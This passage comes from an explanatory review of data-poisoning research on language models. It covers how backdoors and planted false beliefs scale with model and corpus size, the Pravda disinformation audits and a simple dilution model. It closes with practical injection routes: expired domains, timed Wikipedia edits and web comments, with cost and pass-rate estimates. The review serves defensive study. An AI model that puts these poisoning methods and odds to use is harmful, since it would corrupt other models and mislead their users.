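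Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, as its larger versions appeared less susceptible than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be related to Google's use of larger models to teach smaller ones in the family. It may also be that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones being unusually robust. Without Gemma 2, the trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours.

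Sample efficiency may not be the whole explanation. Bowen and colleagues point out that safety training might be easier to remove from larger models. That could explain the results on harmful requests, but would not obviously explain those on views of Biden. They propose testing whether larger models also learn harmless behaviours faster, by the same margin.

The strongest evidence that model size affects a backdoor's success comes from pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares models of three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same 0.1% poisoning rate. The finished agents issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Since the corpus was the same, the amount of clean data cannot explain the difference. The researchers hypothesise that larger models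 retain the backdoor better through post-training, so the smaller ones may have learned it and then lost it.

Other results are less consistent. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the written reasoning that models learn from, found that success rose with model size. Guo and colleagues found a slight decline in their mathematics experiments, from 74% at 3 billion parameters to 67% at 7 billion and 64% at 14 billion. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), Karlsen and Eilertsen trained a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model to dismiss security alerts about one user, and 100 mislabelled alerts were enough to make both models do so every time. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the smaller model already dismissed 71% of such alerts after training on clean data.

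Most of these experiments measured how strongly a fixed amount of poison affected each model, not how many poisoned samples each model needed. Tan and colleagues came closer to measuring that number by varying the poison count at different model sizes. The threshold was about 50 poisoned samples for both 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, which would put $b$ near zero for that backdoor. If $b$ is larger for other attacks and dilution is as weak in pretraining as in fine-tuning, poisoning larger models should take fewer samples.

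## How much poison changes what a language model says is true?

In experiments, a few hundred thousand to 5 million tokens of false text have measurably changed what language models say about a product, a fact or a medical topic. Five million tokens is about 10,000 short articles, or 12 times as much text as the gibberish backdoor required. Many of the changes were modest, and in one study ordinary post-training removed most of the effect.

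A belief attack affects answers to ordinary questions, so it reaches far more people than a backdoor does. But it is also easier to discover, because a tester only has to ask about the right subject. The model also trains on whatever the clean corpus contains on that subject, which can counteract the false text.

### Brand preferences planted in web comments

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments under web pages could make a model's answers favour one brand over its rival. They used three pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions, with answers that favoured one brand for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of these into the training data, repeating them as often as needed to reach the poison rate, and kept the other 20 for testing.

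They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned each on clean instruction data. Like Zhang and colleagues, they compared the probabilities of two answers that differed only in the brand praised. Clean base models gave the higher probability to the attacker's brand 52 to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs. The headings give the percentage of tokens that were poisoned.

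| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

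At the highest poisoning rate, the base models shifted by about 20 points at every size. This is probably a ceiling, since a tenth as much poison shifted the largest model just as far. At the lowest rate, the largest model shifted nearly four times as much as the smallest.

The larger models trained on more text, so the same poisoning rate gave them more poison. At 0.001%, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on 520,000. If a comment is about 50 tokens long, that is roughly 500 and 10,000 comments. The study therefore doesn't test whether a fixed number of comments would work regardless of corpus size.

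Some of its results allow a rough comparison, because the poisoning rates differ by factors of ten. The 65-million-parameter model poisoned at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model poisoned at 0.001% trained on similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, but the second trained on 11 times as much total text. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. If the shift were proportional to the poison's share of the text, the second should have been much smaller, unless the larger model learned more from each comment. The comparison can't rule out that explanation because model size and corpus size changed together, as in the main gibberish experiment.

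Instruction tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a shift of 2 to 3 points at both the 0.001% and 0.1% rates. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a difference that small could be chance. The agent backdoor showed the opposite trend and was stronger in larger models after post-training.

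The results in the table come from comments written like chat transcripts, with user and assistant labels that a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tested comments with simple question-and-answer labels and comments with no labels. At 0.1%, all three formats shifted the base models by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, however, the unlabelled comments, which are the hardest to filter out, had the smallest remaining effect on the two largest models, essentially none.

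### Medical misinformation

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, which Alber, Oermann and colleagues at New York University published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together account for about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile, a widely used training dataset. They had GPT-3.5 write false but convincing articles and used these to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers about the targeted topics and about other medical subjects.

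The team then looked for the smallest amount of poison that would do harm. Tangermann quotes the main result in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost US$5 to generate.

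According to *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), the team assessed harm through blinded clinical review, in which the assessors do not know which model wrote a passage. This is better evidence of the risk to patients than a comparison of two probabilities, because it concerns text that a user could read. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, describes the test prompts as adversarial, so the effect on ordinary questions might be smaller.

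A 4.8% increase is weak support for Tangermann's headline, which claims that 0.001% of misinformation compromises "the whole thing". The increase was only moderately significant (p = 0.038), according to the physician Babatunde Carew, who adds that the team used a single training dataset. The result is reasonable evidence that a small amount of false text can do some harm, but it doesn't establish a precise threshold.

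The figure of 0.001% also understates how common the poison was in the text about vaccines, because it is a share of all the training text. If vaccines accounted for 0.1% of the training text, the false articles would make up 1% of the text about vaccines.

The team estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times the original 2,000 articles for a corpus 20 times as large, so the estimate assumes that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the corpus. If the number needed stays fixed, 2,000 would still be enough. The result from the 100-billion-token corpus doesn't show which assumption is right.

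Standard tests missed the damage, as the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not solve the problem. This result differs from what Graf and colleagues found, possibly because models learn a claim more thoroughly from 2,000 different articles than from 40 comments repeated many times.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. Its researchers fine-tuned models on machine-written documents that presented a false claim as true. The models typically began to treat the claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (1 to 5 million tokens in total), though less plausible claims required more. The variety of the documents also mattered. For one implausible claim, a measure of belief based on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers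 used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same total amount of training.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks up the stated relationship between them in a knowledge graph (a database of accepted biomedical facts), and flags statements that the database does not support. In their test it caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with a precision of 81.3%, so almost one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, says the check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. But the check needs a reliable database of facts, so it can't judge matters of opinion, such as whether Citroen makes better cars than Renault.

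### When the answer and its consequences differ

Tian and Rizoiu examined whether a direct test like that of Graf and colleagues, which only compares probabilities, predicts how a model behaves when it has to use the fact. They continued training eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matched control models on the true capitals instead.

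When tested directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100% of cases. The researchers also had each model answer yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities. A fixed rule turned seven answers into a choice from eight cities. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' did. By this measure, the direct test greatly overstated how widely the falsehood affected the models' answers.

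It also missed some of the damage. Accuracy in the game fell by 3 to 26 points, more than the false choices explain, because mixing answers based on the true and the false capital can point to a third city. The researchers retrained some poisoned models on the correct capitals until they passed the direct test almost every time. These models still chose correctly in only 11% of games, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88% for clean models given the same retraining. This result comes from three runs. Models poisoned more mildly, with the true statements left in place, recovered most of their accuracy.

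In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of a short training run of 256,000 tokens. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model then asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

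Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer who searched the model's output for the false figure would have missed the other eight. The passages totaled only about 4,500 tokens, but they came in a concentrated dose at the end of the model's training, so their length is weak evidence of how much poison a pretraining attack would take.

### The Pravda network

The most widely discussed attempt to influence chatbots outside the laboratory involves the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the tactic "LLM grooming". Its members wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks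 flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network's "potential intent" was to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda.

In a March 2025 audit of ten leading chatbots, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network in 33% of their answers (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

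*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 its researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one to allow for randomness. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four (1%) used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, although a third of them presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

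The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two audits. The later researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. In their study, 14 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's prompts. The other 20 came from equally specific prompts based on Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Their sample was also small, and they call the study preliminary.

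Neither audit shows that the network has poisoned a model's training data. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it through a live search, and Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". An answer with no citation could have come from either training data or a search. An auditor could find out which by asking the same questions with web search turned off, or by using an open model whose training data anyone can search.

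An attacker may need only one page to influence an answer based on live search, as with the pranks on AI search summaries, provided that the page ranks highly for the question. Getting a model to learn a claim in training takes far more text. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, warns that retrieved pages can also contain hidden instructions to the model. The review describes this as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that search the web or act as agents.

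### Are rarely discussed subjects easier targets?

The April audit attributes the Pravda citations to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage. If few trustworthy pages answer a question, a search engine is more likely to return an unreliable one. The same might be true of training, since there is little accurate text to offset false text about a neglected subject. Graf and colleagues suspect that less widely used languages are vulnerable for this reason, but they did not test this.

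The best evidence for the idea comes from misinformation that was already on the web. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) estimated how many documents in three public training corpora supported or refuted each of 12 disputed medical claims. Dolma, one of the corpora, contained about 46,000 documents supporting a link between vaccines and autism, but these were only 31% of the documents for or against it. Just 330 documents supported the claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis, but they made up 66% of the documents for or against that claim.

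The models' answers followed the share of support more closely than the number of supporting documents. None of the three models trained on these corpora denied either of the two claims with the highest shares of support, the one about magnet therapy and one that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer. By the same estimates, about 102,000 documents in Dolma refuted the vaccine claim and only about 170 refuted the magnet claim, so an attacker would find it much easier to change the balance for the magnet claim.

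This is a correlation across 12 claims, so it doesn't prove that the share causes the false answers. The estimates are also rough, because a language model classified at most 100 sampled documents per claim. The wording of the question had a large effect too. General-purpose models supported the false claim in 10% of answers when asked whether there was any evidence for it, but in 31% when the question took the claim for granted, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"

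In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were false. Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after a long period without change.

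This supports the view that true text on the same subject protects a model. But common, concrete facts were easier to overturn than specialised ones, the opposite of what the data-void idea predicts. The reason is unclear, but the new training data treated every fact similarly, so the difference presumably comes from what the models had learned before or how easy the false alternatives were to learn.

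The experiment also doesn't show whether the number or the share of false statements matters, because the training set had a fixed size and adding false statements meant removing true ones. To separate the two, researchers would have to pretrain models of one size on a fixed number of false documents and vary only the number of true documents on the same subject. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

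## Why does a large corpus dilute some attacks and not others?

A large corpus probably dilutes poison only to the extent that its clean examples contradict it. An invented trigger phrase appears in almost no clean documents, so extra clean data does little to counteract it. A common word such as "dog" appears in more clean examples as the corpus grows, and those examples dilute an attack on that word. If an attack aims to make the model worse in general, every clean document works against it.

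This would explain why 250 documents planted the gibberish backdoor regardless of corpus size, while the number of poisoned images needed to corrupt a word in an image generator grows in proportion to the number of clean images of what the word describes. It would also explain why general damage to a model depends on the poison rate. Experiments directly support some parts of this explanation, but others are inferred.

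### A simple model

Competing clean data means clean examples that teach the opposite of what the poison teaches. A small regression model shows why its amount could matter more than the size of the whole corpus. Let $w$ be how strongly a model connects a word or trigger with the attacker's chosen output, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With $n$ poisoned samples and $K$ competing clean ones, the regression chooses the $w$ that minimises

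$$n(1-w)^2 + K w^2 + \lambda w^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned samples and the second is the error on the competing clean ones. The third is a penalty, common in machine learning, that keeps a model from relying on a feature it has rarely seen. It works like $\lambda$ extra examples in which the word or trigger has no effect. The solution is

$$w = \frac{n}{n+K+\lambda}$$

Clean documents that contain neither the word nor the trigger do not appear in the formula. If the attack succeeds once $w$ reaches one half, the attacker needs $n = K + \lambda$ samples.

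In an invented case with $\lambda = 100$, the corpus grows from 1 million to 100 million documents. One attacker uses a trigger found in no clean documents, and another targets a word found in 0.1% of clean documents.

| | 1 million documents | 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Competing clean documents, invented trigger | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned documents needed | 100 | 100 |
| Competing clean documents, common word | 1,000 | 100,000 |
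| Poisoned documents needed | 1,100 | 100,100 |

After the same hundredfold growth, the first attack needs no more poisoned samples, while the second needs about 91 times as many. Real attacks have different constants. Nightshade, for example, needed only about 2% as many optimised pictures as there were competing clean ones.

### How good is the evidence?

The best-supported premise is that unrelated clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found this when they halved and doubled the corpus for a model of fixed size, and again when they fine-tuned with a hundred times as many harmless instructions. It may not be true of every backdoor, since unrelated instruction data weakened one without removing it in experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

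There is also direct evidence that competing clean data raises the number of poisoned samples needed, but only for image generators. Shan and colleagues measured this rise in a model they trained from scratch and found it was linear. In a separate test on 15 kinds of object, the attack worked better on the rarer ones.

In that test, a count that included related words predicted an object's vulnerability better than a count of the word alone. The two counts can differ widely. "Sculpture" and "anime" each appear in about 0.03% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, but pictures related to sculpture make up 0.98% of the dataset and those related to anime only 0.036%. If the amount of competing clean data determines how many poisoned images an attack needs, corrupting "sculpture" should take about 27 times as many as corrupting "anime".

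The attacks on pretrained image generators suggest that the timing of the clean data also matters. With plain mislabelling, 1,000 poisoned images succeeded more than 90% of the time, both on the model trained from scratch and on pretrained models that had already trained on over 400 times as many clean images of each concept.

The claim that a rare trigger has no competing clean data is mostly an inference, though a safe one for the triggers in these experiments. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues used three Latin-sounding words that are unlikely to occur together anywhere on the web. Clean examples without the trigger may still compete, because training on thousands of ordinary English continuations might make a model less likely to switch to German even when the trigger is present.

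Clarke and colleagues ran the closest test of this, training a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the classifier mistook only 9.8% of them for a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier still almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

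The poisoned images could have taught the classifier that the shapes of 0 to 4 mean "7" or that the patch does. The added images contradicted only the first association, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with "7". Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model similar to the one above, but with separate weights for the task and the trigger. When the two always occur together, the model's penalty favours putting weight on the task.

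For the same reason, the poison rate can be a misleading measure of a backdoor's strength. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The model responded in German to 59% of prompts with the trigger when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but to none of them when every example was poisoned.

The main weakness in the case for competing clean data is that the flat counts come from language models and the rising ones from image generators, which differ in how they learn and in how researchers measure an attack's success. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to pretrain language models of one size with a fixed number of poisoned documents and vary only the number of clean documents that contain the trigger. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should stay flat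 for an invented phrase and rise for a common one.

Belief attacks should fall somewhere in between, depending on how much the corpus contains about the subject. Graf and colleagues' models had learned hardly any preference between the brands from the clean text, which may be why so little poison shifted them by 10 or 20 points. It would presumably take more poison to teach a model a claim that the clean text contradicts thousands of times, such as a false date for a famous event.

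### General damage and the poison rate

All clean text competes with poison meant to make a model worse at predicting text in general. If the explanation is right, the damage should depend on the poison's share of the whole corpus.

Halder and colleagues measured this damage in language models with 135 million, 388 million, 490 million, 774 million and 1.29 billion parameters. The smallest trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion. They poisoned the training data with short chats in which a trigger was followed by either random text or French.

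The relative rise in perplexity over a matching clean model, $\Delta$, approximately followed a power law in the poison rate by tokens, $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$C$ sets the overall level of damage, and $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. Suppose that 1% poison raises perplexity by 8%. Halving the poison rate would reduce the damage to 2% if $a = 2$, but only to 5.7% if $a = 0.5$. If the amount of poison stayed the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold, the damage would fall to 0.0008% with $a = 2$ and 0.8% with $a = 0.5$.

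The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. In both smaller and larger models, $a$ started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ were higher in larger models. This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the largest model trained on about twice as many tokens as the researchers' formula prescribes.

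A higher $C$ suggests that larger models are more fragile, but a higher $a$ has the opposite effect at low poison rates. For example, suppose a small model has $a = 1$ and a large one has $a = 1.2$ and twice the $C$. At 10% poison, the damage to the large model is about 1.3 times the damage to the small one, but at 0.1% it is only half. An outsider is far more likely to achieve a rate of 0.1% than 10%.

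Some of the damage may come from the clean text that the poison displaces. If poison takes up 1% of a fixed token budget, the model trains on 1% less clean text, which would make it slightly worse even if it learned nothing from the poison. This damage alone would be roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Replacing the poison with harmless filler would show how much of the total damage comes from displacement.

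Whatever the value of $a$, for a given model and length of training, an attacker needs the same poison rate to do the same damage, so the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a poison rate of 1% is 150 billion tokens, or 300 million documents of 500 tokens each. Few attackers could produce that much text and get it into the training data.

### Why the exponent is not simply 2

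In a smooth model that has finished learning, halving the poison rate $\varepsilon$ should cut the damage to a quarter. The model's error on clean text is shaped like a bowl, and training on clean data brings the model to the bottom. Adding poison makes the model settle a short distance away, and that distance is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Because the bowl is nearly flat at the bottom, the rise in error is proportional to the square of the distance, and therefore to $\varepsilon^2$.

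With a single parameter $\theta$, let the clean error be $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the steepness of the bowl, and let the poison's error be $g\theta$, which pulls the parameter in one direction. Training on the mixture minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2 + \varepsilon g\theta$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the minimum is at $\theta \approx -\varepsilon g/h$, where the clean error is about $\varepsilon^2 g^2/(2h)$. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters if the errors are smooth and the bowl curves upwards in every direction.

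Their experiments gave other exponents, so at least one of these conditions must fail in real training. Training may stop before the model reaches a minimum of the loss. Where the loss still has a slope, a small change in the parameters changes the loss in proportion to its size, which gives $a = 1$. But this doesn't explain the exponents above 1 in the larger models.

Halder and colleagues propose that heavy-tailed data is the missing part of the explanation. Data is heavy-tailed when extreme examples are rare but common enough that much of what there is to learn lies in them. A learner might cap the influence of any one example at a level $\tau$. A low cap causes error by discarding information from rare clean examples. Raising the cap reduces this error, say in proportion to $\tau^{-u}$, but also gives the poison more influence, in proportion to $\varepsilon\tau^{v}$.

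The two errors balance when $\tau^{-u} = \varepsilon\tau^{v}$, which makes the cap $\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(u+v)}$. With less poison, the learner can afford a higher cap and learn more from rare examples. Reducing the poison therefore changes the cap as well as the number of bad examples. Both errors are then proportional to $\varepsilon^{u/(u+v)}$, and the damage is proportional to the square of that:

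$$a = \frac{2u}{u+v}$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both 1, $a$ is 1, and if $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 1, $a$ is about 1.33. Without a heavy tail, raising the cap removes the first error very quickly, which corresponds to a very large $u$, and $a$ returns to 2.

Nobody sets such a cap when training a language model, but Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training has a similar effect. A model learns some patterns quickly and others very slowly, so stopping training leaves the slowest ones unlearned. The loss is almost flat in those slow directions, so a little poison can move the parameters a long way. They measured the curvature of a model with 168 million parameters after 3 billion tokens and found the kind of heavy tail their argument requires. The connection to real training is still a hypothesis, because it also assumes that the runs lasted about as long as it takes for the two errors to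 balance.

The researchers also solved a simpler regression model exactly and found that the exponent depends on how much clean data there is per parameter. When each parameter had many clean samples, they averaged the poison away, and the exponent was $2 - 2/q$, where $q$ measures how quickly extreme examples become rare. When each parameter had only a few, a single poisoned sample could outweigh them, and the exponent was $q/(q+2)$. For $q = 2$, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, and simulations confirmed both.

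This is the same mechanism as competing clean data, but acting on a single parameter. Extra clean text protects a model much less if most of the rare things it learns still have only a handful of examples. Halder and colleagues caution that the power law they measured may therefore not extend to very low poison rates.

### What happens with trillions of tokens?

Larger models learn more from each sample, which might offset some of the dilution in a larger corpus. This, as well as competing clean data, could help explain why the number of poisoned samples needed stays flat.

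Suppose that the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the 0.3 power of corpus size when model size is fixed, and that increasing model size exactly offsets this growth when model and corpus grow together at the Chinchilla ratio. The gibberish backdoor would then still take 250 documents in a model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It would take nearly 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 94 times its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. If dilution came only from competing clean data, both models would need about 250.

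Forgetting could make very long runs harder to poison even if nothing in the corpus contradicts the poison. With 250 documents spread evenly, the gap between them averaged 48 million tokens for the smallest model in the main gibberish experiment and about 1 billion for the largest. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the gap would be 60 billion. If a model forgets most of what it learned from one poisoned document before it reaches the next, the backdoor may never form. In the regression formula, forgetting would be a penalty $\lambda$ that grows with the length of training.

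As a rough estimate, if a poisoned document lost half its effect every 260 billion tokens (the length of the longest run in that experiment), a run of 15 trillion tokens would need around 7,200 poisoned documents, about 29 times the 250 needed in that run. Actual forgetting may be slower. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean text, the German backdoor faded roughly logarithmically, meaning that each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same amount and most of the loss comes early.

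Learning-rate schedules should matter less. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so poisoned documents near the end have less effect. But a longer run stretches the schedule, so the same proportion of randomly placed poison still falls in each part of it. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments, a steadily falling learning rate gave similar results to a constant one when the poison was shuffled into the training data.

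The overall learning rate could have a modest effect, because developers often use lower rates for larger models. Halder and colleagues trained their largest model at half the learning rate of their smallest. If the relationship from the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments held in pretraining, halving the rate would raise the number of poisoned samples needed by about 50%.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, limits how much an attacker gains from copying the same sample. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues gave their largest model about 26,000 copies of each of their 40 comments. A filter that removed every repeated comment would leave about 2,000 of the 52 million poisoned tokens. However, the document-level filter they tested did not reduce the comments' survival, presumably because each comment was on a different page. The gibberish backdoor would be harder to remove by deduplication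 because every poisoned document contained different random text. In either case, deduplication doesn't make the remaining samples weaker as the corpus grows.

Training on the same corpus more than once affects the two kinds of attack differently. Two passes double both the poisoned samples and the clean ones that compete with them. In the earlier invented example, the attacker with the rare trigger would need 50 documents instead of 100, because the poisoned samples have to overcome only the fixed penalty. The attacker targeting a common word in the smaller corpus would need 1,050 instead of 1,100.

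## How many samples must be released for enough to reach training?

Graf and colleagues published estimates in July 2026 that an attacker would have to try about 740 web pages to get one poisoned comment into a language model's training data. At that rate, 250 poisoned comments would take about 190,000 pages. Other routes have very different odds. Someone who bought an expired web address listed in an image dataset would almost certainly reach later downloads, while text in online advertisements hardly ever ends up in a training corpus.

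The pretraining experiments give the number of poisoned samples in the corpus, because the researchers put them there directly. An outsider has to release more, since crawlers miss some samples and filters remove others. If $n$ samples must reach the corpus and each has an inclusion probability of $p$, the number to release is

$$N = \frac{n}{p}$$

Releasing $N$ samples is enough only on average, so an attacker who needs 250 to get through has roughly an even chance of falling short. If each sample got through independently of the others, releasing 14% more would raise the chance of success to about 98%. In practice, one blocklist entry can remove every page on a website, which makes the number that gets through harder to predict.

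### Expired web addresses

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined whether an outsider could do so and described two ways that worked at the time.

One attack exploited the way developers share image datasets. LAION-400M is a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new picture with the original caption.

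The researchers found that 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost at most US$60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, less than US$1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the domains had already expired.

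To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests without serving any images. They calculated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

An attacker who buys expired domains can change the pictures but not their captions, so few of the pictures would be useful for attacking a single concept. If 0.1% of LAION-400M's captions mention dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, the dataset has about 400,000 dog pictures, and Nightshade's 2% rule would require 8,000 poisoned ones. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or 40,000 pictures, would have only about 40 dog pictures. Buying every expired domain would provide fewer than 3,000, assuming that dog pictures are no more common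 on expired domains than elsewhere.

The attack is better suited to targets with little competing clean data. The researchers made a model misclassify one particular picture by replacing 1,000 images on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total.

Six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since added a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check protects developers from swapped pictures but also rejects many harmless ones. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online from one dataset collected in 2018, 1.8 million no longer matched the original files, often because a website had resized or re-encoded them. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the study had no hashes.

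### Timed edits to Wikipedia

The other method used Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. If a bad edit is in place when the snapshot process copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer reverts it. The process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed each edit to land just before the process reached that article.

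The researchers estimated from past editing records, without making any edits themselves, that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would have made it into a snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one. This gives some support to Graf and colleagues' suspicion that models for less widely used languages are more exposed to poisoning.

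If 6.5% of malicious edits reached an English snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into it. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The 6.5% estimate comes from ordinary reverted edits, and volunteers would probably remove gibberish sooner.

The team suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before releasing each snapshot to include volunteers' corrections. In their data, volunteers reverted about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

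### Comments under web pages

Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Almost all the rest come from Common Crawl, whose pages are spread over so many sites that an attacker cannot know which will end up in the corpus. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated the odds of comments reaching the corpus when an attacker posts them across many sites.

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl collection for comment sections. In copies of the pages that had them, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through the software that the makers of Dolma 3 use to extract and filter text. They posted nothing on real websites.

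| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page is in English | 40.4% |
| The page passes an automatic quality rating | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to what is left after the stage before it. The last three multiply to about 5.5%, which gives

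$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

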